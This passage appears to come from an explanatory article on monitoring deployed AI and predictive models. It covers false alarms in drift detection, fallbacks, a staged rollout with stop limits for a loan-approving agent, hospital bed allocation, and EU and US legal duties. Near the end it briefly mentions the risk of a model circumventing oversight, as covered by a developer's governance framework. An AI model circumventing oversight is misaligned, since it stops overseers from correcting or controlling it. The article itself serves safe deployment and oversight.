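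But the published rates suggest that the model ranked patients about as well as before. In both years, its top tenth included 48% of the patients who died or entered the hospital. The difference was that these outcomes had become rarer, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, perhaps because people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. An alarm based on the first measure would have gone off, but one based on the second would not have. Retraining could have done little about that decline, and removing the variables that had changed most didn't help.

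Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If a monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a sequential test that limits the chance of a false alarm while data keep arriving. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) addresses false alarms caused by input changes that don't harm performance. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), larger batches of data generally improved detection, though one method did well even with the smallest. Larger batches also take longer to collect.

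An alarm helps only if there is something safer to switch to. *dashi* (2026), which introduces software for analyzing changes in medical data, suggests switching to a model built for the new conditions, recalibrating the old one, or revalidating it before unrestricted use. All three normally require data from the new conditions. Until those data arrive, people can make the decisions, or the system can use a simpler rule or do less. A simpler rule may fail for the same reason as the model, so doing less is often the safest choice.

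### A loan agent from first backtest to full use

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends moving from retrospective tests to a silent run, an early clinical study, a randomized trial and then surveillance. The lender in the earlier examples could follow a similar order if it wanted an AI agent to approve its loans. It makes 1,000 loans a month, and normally 20 of them default within a year, at a cost of $10,000 each. It writes down its limits before it starts:

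| Stage | What the agent may do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Read ten years of old applications as they stood at the time | It doesn't beat the current approval rule, or does much worse in any one year |
| Held-out slump | Read another lender's applications from 2007 to 2010 | The lender couldn't survive a year of such losses |
| Parallel run, six months | Read live applications and record decisions that nobody sees | More than 140 early missed payments in 3,000 loans, or faults in the data feeds |
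| Limited release, one year | Decide a random tenth of applications, up to a maximum loan | More than 36 early missed payments in its first 600 loans |
| Full use | Decide all but a random 5% of applications | Worse results than staff, or a collapse in house sales by struggling borrowers |

The backtest is the weakest stage. The lender has no outcomes for applicants it rejected. If the agent is a language model, its training text will show how the housing market developed, even though it won't include these borrowers' defaults. Only loans made after its training cutoff can test it without that hindsight, and those may be too recent to have defaulted.

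The lender's own records contain no slump, so it uses another lender's records of one. If defaults tripled to 6%, the lender would lose $7.2 million on a year's 12,000 loans instead of $2.4 million. If it couldn't survive that loss, it would have to lend less, whether staff or an agent approved the loans.

The parallel run uses missed payments in each loan's first three months, because waiting for defaults would take a year. Suppose 4% of borrowers normally miss a payment in that period. The loans made in the first three months of the run would then produce about 120 missed payments, and a count above 140 would be unusual. This stage would also reveal problems like the wrong image format in Toronto.

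In the limited release, the agent approves about 100 loans a month. A sound agent would exceed the limit of 36 missed payments about 1% of the time, while one whose borrowers missed payments twice as often would stay within it about 4% of the time. Random assignment also helps identify why missed payments rose, since a rise that includes borrowers approved by staff probably reflects a change in the market, while for a rise only among the agent's borrowers, the agent is probably the cause. Even if defaults tripled, the agent's loans would produce only 48 extra defaults in a year of this stage, costing $480,000.

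Early missed payments would not reveal the slump in the earlier example, however, because about 60 borrowers run out of money each month, the same as before. Normally 40 of them sell their houses and repay, but in the slump these sales stop. If the lender tracked house sales, it could react after one month and 1,000 new loans, instead of in the fifth month, after 5,000. That would prevent about 160 defaults, or $1.6 million in losses, if the slump continued. But the lender would track these sales only if someone like the loan officer had explained why they mattered. The fallback should be fewer and smaller loans, because the old approval rule also depends on borrowers being able to sell.

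An agent that allocates hospital beds would produce outcomes much sooner than one that makes loans. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital silently tested a length-of-stay model on 1,052 admissions over six months. But a hospital can't limit the harm as a lender can, by setting a maximum loan. A bed given to one patient is unavailable to another, so a trial should compare whole wards or weeks instead of individual patients. The nurses who would take over if the agent failed should keep making some of the decisions, or they may get out of practice.

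### Legal duties after release

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or triage emergency patients as high-risk. Their providers must have a plan for collecting and analyzing performance data throughout a system's life, and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. An organization that uses such a system must monitor it, and suspend its use if it has reason to believe the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for these uses until December 2027 at the latest.

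In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and what the risks are. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This suits a model that needs regular refitting, but a change made in response to an unexpected shift in conditions may fall outside the plan and need a new review.

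Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act and California's frontier AI law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks under both laws. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, some models that only its staff use.

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that the FDA and European authorities stress monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance. A hospital therefore has to choose its own performance measures and the limits at which it stops using a model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.
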